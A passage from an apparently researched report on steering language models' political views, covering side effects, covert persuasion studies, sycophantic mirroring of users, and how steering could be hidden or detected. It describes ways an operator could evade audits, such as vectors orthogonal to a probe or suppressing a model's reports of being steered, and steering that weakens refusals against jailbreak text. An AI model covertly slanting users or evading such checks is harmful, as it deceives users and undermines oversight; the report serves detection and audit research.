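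| Persona during steering | Its own cosines | Helpful assistant's cosines | Opposite persona's cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

A persona's own cosines best predicted its side effects, and the differences in cosine between the personas predicted the differences in side effects (0.69). The assistant's cosines did nearly as well for the liberal persona, because most relations between concepts, such as the closeness of "kind" to "good", do not depend on politics. A forecast made from the default model would therefore get many side effects right, but its errors would fall mainly where partisans disagree, which is where someone steering political views most needs accuracy. Even the best forecasts leave about half of the variation in side effects unexplained.

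Fixed probes also gave politically slanted readings. The researchers trained probes, without a persona, for truth on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles and for morality on everyday acts such as lying to a supervisor about being ill. Each probe used either the whole activation, eight sparse autoencoder features or a few hand-picked words. The three types were 94% to 99% accurate at judging whether new statements were true and about 99% accurate on morality. Accuracy on these ordinary statements mostly stayed high under both personas.

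They then applied the same probes to disputed claims on topics such as climate change and election integrity. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the whole-activation probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% with no persona and 98% with the liberal persona. With the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three types of probe. Moral judgments shifted even more. For acts that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability that the act was acceptable was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

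The high reading without a persona isn't necessarily bias, since on some of these subjects the claims that liberals endorse are true. The change between personas is harder to explain this way, because the facts stayed the same. The probes may be registering what the model is about to say in character, but an auditor who relied on them to identify true statements would still be misled. Similarly, an operator who steered with the morality probe's direction to make a model "more ethical" could not assume that the direction meant the same thing after a user assigned the model a political role.

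### Directions that flip during a conversation

A conversation can have a similar effect without any explicit persona. Lampinen and colleagues found that true and false answers can swap places along a "factual" direction during role-play. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings quickly swung back and forth as the model spoke for each side. Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect, so the role the model seems to be playing probably matters more than the topic.

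Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model along a direction that predicted whether the correct answer to a factual question was "yes". At the start of a conversation, this made the model answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. After they replayed a conversation in which the model had praised the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god, the same steering made it answer "no" more often. But the steering had much the same effect before and after the conversation about consciousness. Testing a vector in one long conversation therefore gives little assurance about how it will work in another.

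Representations changed most in the largest model tested, which has 27 billion parameters, somewhat less in a 12-billion-parameter version, and hardly at all in a 4-billion-parameter version. Most steering experiments use small models, so they may understate the problem in the models that people use. However, the study covered only a few conversations and did not test a left–right direction, so it is unclear whether political steering would reverse in the same way.

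Ordinary instructions can also override a vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), vectors for the Big Five traits were useful for detecting personality, but their effect on the output depended heavily on context. Explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode them, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula would predict for a strong enough prompt.

### Predicting whether a vector will work

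Even on short, similar questions, a steering vector can move some answers toward the intended one and others away from it. Braun (2025) calls questions in the second group "anti-steerable" in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen. Braun used contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of questions from Anthropic's model-written collection, and looked for signs in the training activations that a vector would be unreliable.

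Behaviours were easier to steer and had fewer anti-steerable questions when their training pairs agreed more closely. Suppose the examples in one pair differ by (1, 1) and those in another differ by (1, −1). The average difference is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If the differences are (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) instead, the average is (0.2, 0) and the cosine with each is only 0.2, so the steering vector matches neither pair closely. Behaviours were also easier to steer and had fewer anti-steerable questions when their positive and negative examples were further apart along the steering vector relative to their spread.

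Some of this relationship follows from the method. Braun added the average difference without rescaling it, so pairs that agreed produced a longer vector and a stronger push, as in the example. The link with anti-steerable questions is more convincing, because a stronger push in a bad direction should not reduce the number of answers that move the wrong way.

Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven different ways. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. Side effects depend on a vector's direction, so two operators could make vectors for the same behaviour that are about equally effective but have different side effects.

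With more models, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar pattern. They used a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = ‖v‖² / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples),

where v is the difference between the two averages. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how much each unit of steering changed the answers. It remained a good predictor after they allowed for differences between datasets or layers.

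To find out why, they created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the property. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the estimated vector matched that direction (0.91), but not with how much the underlying directions could overlap (−0.01). A high ratio is therefore a sign that a vector will have its intended effect, but is probably of little use for predicting its side effects. The researchers tested real models with multiple-choice questions and did not check whether steering damaged longer answers.

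A language model normally scores candidate words after its last layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the same scoring step to earlier layers and measured how often the correct word came first. For 24 simple concepts in five models, the highest rate at any layer predicted the largest effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct word came first about 70% of the time for a concept involving continents, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 77 percentage points. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the rate was below 5%, and steering typically changed the probability by less than one point.

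According to Billa, a vector works if it points towards the right words. A model may also hold the information in a form that the scoring step can't yet use. Adding a simple average difference then fails, though a more flexible method might succeed. Steering at the layers that Billa's method selected also changed answers to unrelated prompts less, relative to the intended effect.

The method may not transfer to political outlooks. Billa's main tests had one-word answers, and the recommended layers were mostly near the end of the model. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, steering late layers had almost no effect on the slant of essays. Late layers can hold a word like "France" ready for output, but they can't hold a conservative view of immigration in the same way.

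A more basic limit is that one straight direction may not suit every prompt. *Curveball Steering* (2026) examined eight concepts, including power-seeking, sadness and rudeness, and found that the right direction to push the model's activations depended on where they started. A single vector is therefore a compromise between the directions that suit different starting points. Following a curved path helped most for behaviours such as power-seeking, so it is plausible that complicated political outlooks would also need more than one straight direction.

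### Testing whether steering damages other behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, ran a broad test of side effects. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the aim of reducing bias, reducing hallucination (unsupported or contradictory statements) or making the models comply with harmful requests. They then measured behaviour on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is

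√(average of (score after steering − score before)²),

taken over the datasets that the steering was not meant to change. If three such scores change by 0, 3 and −12 points, the entanglement is √(153/3), or about 7 points. Squaring prevents rises and falls from cancelling out and gives more weight to large changes.

Reasoning scores hardly moved, with an average entanglement below 2% whatever the target. Social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and normative judgment, which covers everyday morality and political views, changed most. Entanglement in these areas reached more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. An operator who tested only reasoning would have missed the largest side effects.

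Steering against hallucination also shifted the political views that the models expressed. Gemma moved to the left and Llama to the right when choosing between paired political statements, so an operator could not correct for the shift with a general rule. Steering only under certain conditions, which should limit side effects, did not reliably prevent them. It still made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

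In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé show that even a sensible check can miss a side effect. They steered four models with up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They then tested whether the models kept their general abilities, whether they still refused harmful requests, and whether they still refused them when someone added text designed to get around the refusal.

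All five methods made the models more helpful with harmless requests from the main test set. In the versions meant to preserve proper refusals, general knowledge scores usually changed by no more than three percentage points, though one method did more damage. Steering also made the models easier to manipulate. When plainly harmful requests were asked directly, safety fell by only about one point on average across the 20 combinations of model and method. With the added text, it fell in all 20, by about 16 points on average.

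A test for political side effects could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer steers a model's answers on immigration, then asks it directly about abortion and sees no change. The steering might still change what the model says about abortion when a user argues with it for an hour or asks it to play a senator.

### Changing one belief and nothing else

Overlap between beliefs can be a minor obstacle. Suppose an operator wants a model to oppose a carbon tax without changing its other views. If the direction for opposing the tax has a cosine of 0.3 with each of 20 other political directions, and those have the same cosine with one another, the operator can make a vector at right angles to all 20. The push then has to be only about 17% stronger to have the original effect on the model's view of the tax. If the cosines were all 0.8, the push would have to be more than twice as strong.

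The harder problem is knowing which directions to protect and estimating them well enough. Operators can protect only the beliefs they think of, but users will ask about others too. A correction calculated for the default assistant may also be wrong once a user assigns a persona, because the angles between directions change. None of these studies shows a model changing one political belief while keeping the rest of its views in long, varied conversations.

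A developer who wants to fix a single error, such as a false claim about a vaccine, should therefore probably start with a prompt, since steering tends to fall further behind prompting as the target becomes more specific. Someone who wants to slant one answer secretly has a similar problem, because unexplained changes on other subjects might reveal the steering. Spillover is much less of a problem for someone who wants to promote a whole ideology, since shifting the views a model expresses on one issue may shift related views in the same direction.

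## The risk of imposing or amplifying an ideology

A developer, a hosting company or a government with power over either might use steering to promote an ideology among a chatbot's users. This would work only if the operator had access to the running model, users didn't notice the change, and the slanted answers affected what people think. Anyone who runs a model has that access, and users can't see a steering vector, though the evidence on persuasion is more mixed. Chatbots that argue a case openly can shift opinions by around ten points in one conversation, but in an eight-week test of hidden persuasion in everyday use, the shift was close to zero.

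### Who could steer a model

The developer of a closed model can steer it, and a cloud company that holds a copy of the weights may be able to as well. Many more people can steer open-weight models. Some companies host these models and sell access to businesses that build apps on them. A host could add a political steering vector without telling the developer, the businesses or their customers. A business that only rents access can usually write the model's instructions but can't change its activations.

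Governments could impose an ideology through any of these companies. Since 2023, for example, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Companies can comply by training a model or filtering its answers, and they could also use steering.

The technical barrier is low. Tam did all the computing on one Nvidia H200, a processor built for data centres. If it rents for $4 an hour, the 50 hours for the final probes and autoencoders would cost about $200, and the 1,000 hours of development about $4,000. Much of that time presumably went into training 70 sparse autoencoders, which Tam used to find out what the partisan direction consisted of. Someone who only wanted to slant a model could skip the autoencoders. Kim and colleagues found their directions with 552 short prompts, one for each politician.

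Those were small models, but larger ones need not be much harder to steer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in conversations with thousands of people. They trained 32 candidate vectors on eight H200s, for this model and a smaller one, and had another model grade the results. A company that can afford to host a model of this size can also afford this training and grading.

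A slanted model has influence only if people use it, and attracting users is probably harder than obtaining a steering vector. Established developers and hosts already have users. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that wealthy people could fund cheap or popular models as political investments, much as they fund newspapers.

### What users can see

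Tam considers lack of transparency the central problem, since people using a chatbot don't see the steering vector. But they usually don't see the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) either, so steering is no better hidden from ordinary users than a prompt is.

Steering is harder to detect than instructions in a prompt, for people who know more about how chatbots work. A business that writes its own system prompt might assume it controls what the model has been told, and it would find nothing wrong if the host was steering the model. Journalists and researchers sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its instructions, but a steering vector would not appear in them. Steering could also hide a slant from some of the operator's own staff, although whoever maintains the software that runs the model could find it.

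All of these people can still read the answers, but a user who talks to only one chatbot has little to compare them with and may have no reason to suspect a slant in advice on topics such as where to live.

### Whether slanted answers change minds

Several large randomised experiments have tested whether chatbots can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults each discuss one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) covered the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Aldahoul and colleagues used proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little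 effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared open and hidden arguments about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

| Study | People | Exposure | Effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | One conversation, about 9 minutes | About 9 to 12 points out of 100 for leading models | 36–42% after a month (GPT-4o) |
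| Lin and colleagues | Voters in three countries | One conversation, 3 to 5 exchanges | About 2 to 4 points out of 100 in the US | About a third after more than a month |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | 1,523 | Three minutes per topic | 10.6 percentage points more when told to argue a side | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Part of 3,160 | One conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | Not measured |
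| Velez and colleagues, hidden | 3,160 | Eight weeks of ordinary use | 0.034 standard deviations | Not measured |

None of these experiments used steering. The researchers wrote prompts telling the models what to argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues also trained some models to be more persuasive.

Accounts differ on the size of the shift among Americans in Lin and colleagues' study. One of its researchers told Scientific American that it was "on the order of a couple of percentage points", while PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* puts it at nearly four points. Scientific American describes the results from about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles as even more striking. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the study can't show how people respond when they don't know this. The effects may extend to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence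 can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people signed real British petitions.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A steered model that invents quotations could be more persuasive for a similar reason, since a named source with a specific number looks like evidence.

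#### Leaning and arguing

Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment best separates the effect of a model's slant from the effect of telling it to argue. For each topic, they chose models whose survey answers had been especially liberal or conservative. They told some to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The models told to behave naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points), and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

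The models that argued a side had a clear effect, though it may be smaller than it sounds. The study defines its figures as the difference between people who talked to conservative-leaning models and people who talked to liberal-leaning ones. If the two groups moved equally far in opposite directions, each moved by half that difference.

The researchers measured the models' political lean from one-word answers to survey questions, and the same models may have given balanced answers in conversation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether slanted answers are harmless when no one has told the model to persuade. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that, in another experiment that year, models with a partisan bias shifted people's policy opinions and how they divided up a budget, even when the shift went against their own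 party. Recognising the bias gave people little protection.

A steered model could resemble either a prompted model or a natural one, depending on how strongly it is steered. At high strengths, Kim and colleagues' models wrote essays that plainly argued for one side. Such essays should persuade people about as well as a prompted argument of the same quality. Weak steering that changed only a few words might have no more effect than the natural models in Aldahoul and colleagues' study.

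#### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot app, which people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

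The researchers also estimated how the chatbot would affect a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation would have moved 21% of people towards the side it argued, and the hidden arguments about 1%. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. If a million voters all used such a chatbot, the hidden arguments might have no useful effect or might shift as many as 37,000 votes.

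The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app. This rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because even among people the arguments did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments may have been too short, since the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

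Participants with the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Each difference was about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. A company that tried this could lose customers, although people in the experiment did not use the chatbot noticeably less.

Political steering could expose users to more slanted answers than the hidden instructions did, because the instructions promoted a single policy, whereas a left–right vector would slant answers on every political subject. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have four or five of these in eight weeks, about twice as many as participants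 had about basic income. The user would have raised the subject in many of them, so the answer would be longer and the user more likely to read it closely.

On the other hand, the people who most often bring up politics tend to have opinions that are hard to change. Users and outside researchers would also have more chances to notice a slant that affected many subjects. I expect a broad vector would have a larger effect than the hidden instructions did, but nobody has measured this.

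#### An experiment that did use steering

Kirk and colleagues steered their Llama model to be warmer or colder, not more left-wing or right-wing. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a version with one of five steering strengths, and another 1,506 people had only a single conversation. After four weeks, people who had used warmer versions rated the model about 14 points out of 100 higher on being like a friend than people who had used colder ones. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe AI is conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief.

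This shows that an operator can change some of what ordinary people believe by having them talk to a steered model for weeks. But beliefs about AI may be unusually easy to change by talking to a friendly AI. Half of the participants discussed British policy. The model argued for a proposal, and the researchers measured participants' support for it before and after. The steering changed the model's manner but not the side it took, so even these conversations did not test political steering.

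### One ideology for everyone, or each user's own

An operator who wants to impose a view would steer every conversation in the same direction. An operator could also push each conversation towards what that user already thinks. The formula would be

h′ = h + αsv,

where v points towards conservatism and s is 1 for users who seem conservative, −1 for users who seem liberal and 0 for everyone else. Imposing conservatism means setting s to 1 for all users. Imposing a view could shift the average opinion of a population, while amplifying users' own views could leave the average unchanged and drive people further apart.

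#### Guessing a user's politics

The operator has to know or guess people's views to amplify them. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B could tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts. The posts came from 3,511 Debate.org members who stated their party and 1,992 Reddit users who were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum.

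They measured success with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications. Guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect identification 1. GPT-4o scored only 0.62 on Reddit from a single text, and Llama 0.53. But when GPT-4o combined a user's texts and relied on those it was most confident about, it scored 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on Debate.org, using only posts outside the politics category. Posts about religion, economics and health were more revealing than those about sport, music or fashion.

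If a model guesses a user's side correctly 80% of the time, it pushes one user in five the wrong way, and the average push towards a user's own side is 0.8α − 0.2α = 0.6α. An operator could reduce these mistakes by steering only when the model is confident.

Guessing users' politics from chatbot conversations might be harder than guessing from forum posts. People who argue on Debate.org or win approval in a partisan forum are probably more political than most, and a request to fix a spreadsheet reveals less than a post about religion. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could collect clues for months, and some users will say which side they are on.

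#### Reasons to amplify, and the likely effects

An operator may amplify users' views without any political aim, because agreeing with customers is better for business than arguing with them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones, so models learn to agree. Steering for warmth can have a related effect. When Kirk and colleagues did this, the model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. A company that steered its model to be friendlier could make it agree with liberals and conservatives alike, without using a political vector.

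People may also be easier to persuade when a chatbot argues for their side. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, models moved people about 6 percentage points less when arguing against their party than when arguing for it. The researchers had predicted the opposite and had seen the opposite in their pilot, so this finding needs replication. The result also conflicts with PsyPost's account of Lin and colleagues' study, in which chatbots were particularly effective with supporters of the opposing candidate.

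Most of these experiments tried to change people's minds, so we can learn little from them about what months of agreement would do. Amplified views might also spread through what people write. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that people who use AI to write political posts will tend to reinforce their own group's position. Using AI might also soften their replies to opponents, but most political discussion online happens among people who already agree.

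### Whether models already mirror their users

Tam makes the stronger claim that models already do this, using the partisan direction to infer which side a user is on and write answers to match.

Tam's experiments don't test that claim. The prompts contained no information about a user, and Tam moved the activations by hand. The probe had learned to identify the party of the politician who wrote a tweet, and a model could represent that without applying it to the person it is talking to. Moving activations along the direction changes the output, but ordinary conversations may not move them the same way.

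There is better evidence that models mirror users, though it comes from studies of models' answers, not their activations. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions about contentious subjects in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in politically loaded words, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change in wording reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. When a short biography said that the user was liberal or conservative, every model with enough usable answers moved towards that side. The user's race, gender, age and education had much less effect.

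In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas to separate the effect of users' stated opinions from that of the groups they said they belonged to. Some models were swayed more by an opinion and others by a label such as "Committed Conservatives", and a model that was very sensitive to one wasn't necessarily sensitive to the other. Together, the two usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

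A model that shifts its answers towards a user's politics may amplify the user's views or just offset its own slant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* describes a study by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models became less liberal when the user was conservative. Suppose a model's answers score −2 by default, on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), and shift two points towards any user who states a side. A conservative then gets neutral answers, at 0, while a liberal gets answers at −4, twice the default slant.

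Imposing and amplifying can also happen together. Fu and colleagues found that giving models a political persona in the system prompt changed the models' starting position but had little effect on how far users could then move them. If steering works the same way, an operator could shift everyone's answers to the right while the model continued to lean towards each user's politics. A liberal and a conservative would both get more conservative answers than before, but their answers would still differ.

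Tam's explanation would be easy to test. A researcher could give Llama the biographies from Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study and check whether the conservative ones move its activations towards the Republican end of Tam's direction. If they do, ablating the direction should reduce the difference between the model's answers to liberal and conservative users. If the difference stayed the same, the model would have to be mirroring users through some other mechanism.

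### Cases of deliberate adjustment

The best-known cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and began publishing the prompts. That July, after xAI added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI then removed the instruction.

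Both episodes involved written instructions, and nothing in xAI's explanations points to steering. But they show that someone inside a company can quickly change the politics of a widely used chatbot, perhaps without permission. Users noticed both changes almost at once because they were so clumsy. A subtler change might never have become public, so known cases are a poor guide to how often companies make such changes or what methods they use.

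At least one company has let the public use a steered model, but openly and with no political aim. For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic offered a version of Claude in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge in response to almost anything.

Training can shift a model's politics even if nobody intends it to. Aldahoul and colleagues gave policy questions to three models before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions. On a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about 4, all three models moved left by between 1.0 and 3.4 points and ended up close to strong Democrats. Because the models came from different companies, the common shift looks more like a side effect of similar training methods than a deliberate attempt to change their politics. The questions allowed only support or opposition,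 so the results may exaggerate how one-sided the models are in conversation.

### What steering adds to prompts and training

One objection is that steering hardly matters, because an operator can already slant a model with a prompt. Writing one takes a few minutes and no knowledge of activations. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, a mild instruction to argue one side was enough to produce the whole persuasive effect. Training takes more work but is also effective. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, as much as one version of GPT-4o.

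Steering is also not generally better than prompting at making a model show a trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored both methods on this. Steering did slightly better for personality, at 90.8 against 87.9 for a prompted Llama, but much worse for imitating public figures, at 51.4 against 89.1. An operator might therefore get a generally conservative tone from a steering vector, but would need a prompt to make the model argue like a particular senator.

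I think the sceptic is mostly right about an operator nobody is watching. Steering is a particular worry only if it is easier to conceal, adjust or aim at individual users than other methods are.

#### Concealment

The best of these arguments is that steering can be concealed. xAI now publishes Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can check them for political instructions. If a company slanted its model's answers by steering instead, the published prompt would be complete and accurate but wouldn't reveal the slant. A host serving an open-weight model could hide a slant in the same way, even if its customers wrote the prompts themselves.

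Neither steering nor retraining changes the prompt, but retraining produces new weights that someone could compare with the originals. An operator can switch on a steering vector for the month before an election and then delete it, and the stored weights will stay the same throughout.

Users may also find it harder to talk a steered model out of its role. Kirk and colleagues had simulated users ask for a different style partway through a conversation, for example by telling a cold model to talk like a close friend. Warmth scores moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale for prompted models, but by less than 0.25 for strongly steered ones. A model steered toward an ideology might change equally little when a user asks it to be neutral. This probably depends on the vector and its strength, because explicit instructions consistently overrode steering in earlier work with the Big Five traits.

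However, as Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, where outsiders can look for it.

#### Fine adjustment

An operator can increase α in small steps, perhaps over months, so that no single change is noticeable. Kirk and colleagues chose steering over prompting partly for this kind of control. Each unit of steering raised their Llama model's warmth by 2.4 points out of ten. An equivalent step in the wording of a prompt raised GPT-4o's warmth by 0.8 points and Claude's by 1.8. However, this comparison involved different models, and a larger effect per step doesn't mean more precise control.

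The slant of any single answer also remains hard to predict, as it was for the essays in Kim and colleagues' study. This matters less to someone who cares only about the average slant over millions of conversations.

A slant too small to notice may also be too small to persuade. Velez and colleagues' chatbot was restrained to avoid suspicion, and it barely changed anyone's mind. To have more effect, it would have had to raise the subject more often or argue harder, which users would have been more likely to notice. Steering might improve this trade-off by slanting advice that people don't think of as political, but it is unknown whether that would change anyone's politics.

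#### Targeting

An operator can run one copy of a model and use a different α for every conversation. The operator could steer only users in one region, or only those who seem undecided. An outside researcher who tested the chatbot from another region would find nothing unusual. This is harder to do by retraining, because the operator would need a separate version of the model for each group.

An operator could target particular users through prompts by adding a hidden sentence to only some conversations. Velez and colleagues did something similar when they gave hidden instructions to only some participants' chatbots and chose which side to argue based on each person's view. The only difference with steering would be that the targeting leaves no trace in the text of any prompt.

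Tailoring the arguments to each person also seems to add little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of giving models information about their users, including their initial opinions, demographics and party. This increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, on top of an effect of roughly 9 points. An operator who wants to change votes would probably gain more from choosing whom to steer than from adjusting the message to each person.

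## Detecting concealed steering and deciding what counts as neutral

Anyone who can compare a running model with an untouched copy of its weights can detect steering with near certainty. Users can't do this and have to judge by the model's answers. Published tests of political balance may reveal a strong slant, but they could easily miss steering that affects only some people or topics. People also disagree about what an unslanted answer would look like. The main laws on steering only partly cover the hidden kind.

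### Reading the activations

The probes that Kim and colleagues trained on lawmakers can also score a text as a model writes it, because the probe for each attention head gives a new reading after every token. The researchers used these readings to colour Mistral's essays blue where they were liberal and red where they were conservative. A passage about a woman's right to make decisions about her own body came out blue, and one calling abortion "the intentional termination of a human life" came out red.

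In another blue passage, the model reported that supporters of immigration argue it brings many benefits, but did not endorse their view. A balanced essay should therefore contain both blue and red passages, and an auditor who saw only one paragraph could mistake fair reporting for bias.

Steering with the same probe would leave a different trace. Kim and colleagues' method adds ασθ to the head's activation x, where θ is the list of the probe's weights and σ is the usual spread of the activations. The reading, θ · x, therefore becomes

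θ · (x + ασθ) = θ · x + ασ‖θ‖².

If θ has length 1, σ is 0.05 and α is 20, every reading rises by 1, which is half the width of the scale from −1 to 1. The rise is the same for a soup recipe as for an essay on abortion. An auditor would still need to compare these readings with the unsteered model's, because Tam found a large constant component in an unsteered model's readings too.

An operator who knew which probe the auditor used could evade it with a steering vector at right angles to the probe. A safer check, which needs no probe, is to run the same text through a clean copy of the model and subtract the clean activations from the live ones. If the operator steers the residual stream at layer 18, the two sets match before that layer, apart from rounding errors, and differ there by exactly αv at every steered token. For example, if the clean activation is (2, 1) and the live one is (2.6,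 1.8), the operator has added (0.6, 0.8). The auditor can then test what this vector does.

Subtraction also avoids a weakness of probes, whose readings can shift with the persona. Kozlowski and colleagues showed this shift only for probes of truth and morality, but a probe for slant might be just as unreliable.

The main obstacle is access. A company with a closed model would have to give the auditor the model's weights and live activations, and it could remove the steering vector before the inspection. Kim and colleagues warn that AI providers might use the methods in their paper to deliver biased output on purpose. They place the ethical responsibility on users and the organisations that deploy models, which is little protection if the organisation is doing the steering.

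### Asking the model whether someone is steering it

A user without access could ask the model. In 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey added vectors for single concepts to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude sometimes did. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts, such as bread and justice. At the layer and strength that worked best, the model detected 66% of injections for the easier half of the concepts and 9% for the harder half, or about 37% overall. It raised no false alarms. When the researchers didn't mention injections and asked only whether it noticed anything unusual, the model missed more of them and sometimes reported one that hadn't happened.

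Training can make detection much more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected concepts and tested them on 121 concepts they had not seen in training. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% |
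| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% |

None of the trained models reported steering when there was none. However, Gemma detected almost nothing at strengths below 1, and an operator trying to avoid attention would steer gently. Detection also depended on how the researchers made the vector. Gemma detected 89% of vectors made by the method used in its training and 64% of those made by ridge regression, which Kim and colleagues used for their political vectors. It detected at most 9% of those made by three other methods, including principal component analysis. All of these vectors represented concepts like "London", and a general lean to the left or right might be easier or harder to detect.

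Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83% to 13% after the training, although a weaker version of the training avoided much of the damage. Noticing the steering also did not help models resist it. When the researchers steered models towards wrong answers, the trained Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the original. They attribute part of this difference to the original model's tendency to produce garbled text under strong steering, whereas the trained model gave the wrong answer fluently.

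It is also unclear what a model has detected when it answers "yes" to being asked whether it was steered. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested prompts that said the model was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had distinguished steered trials from normal ones fairly well, often reported these trials as steered too. When the researchers added "someone manipulated the text" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish altered prompts from steering. The models may be detecting only that something is odd, in which case a "yes" would be a reason to investigate but weak evidence of steering.

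A dishonest operator could probably also suppress a model's reports of steering. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ablating the refusal direction raised the rate at which Gemma detected steering from 11% to 64%, with false alarms in 7% of trials without steering. Strengthening that direction might therefore make a model report steering less often.

### Testing the answers

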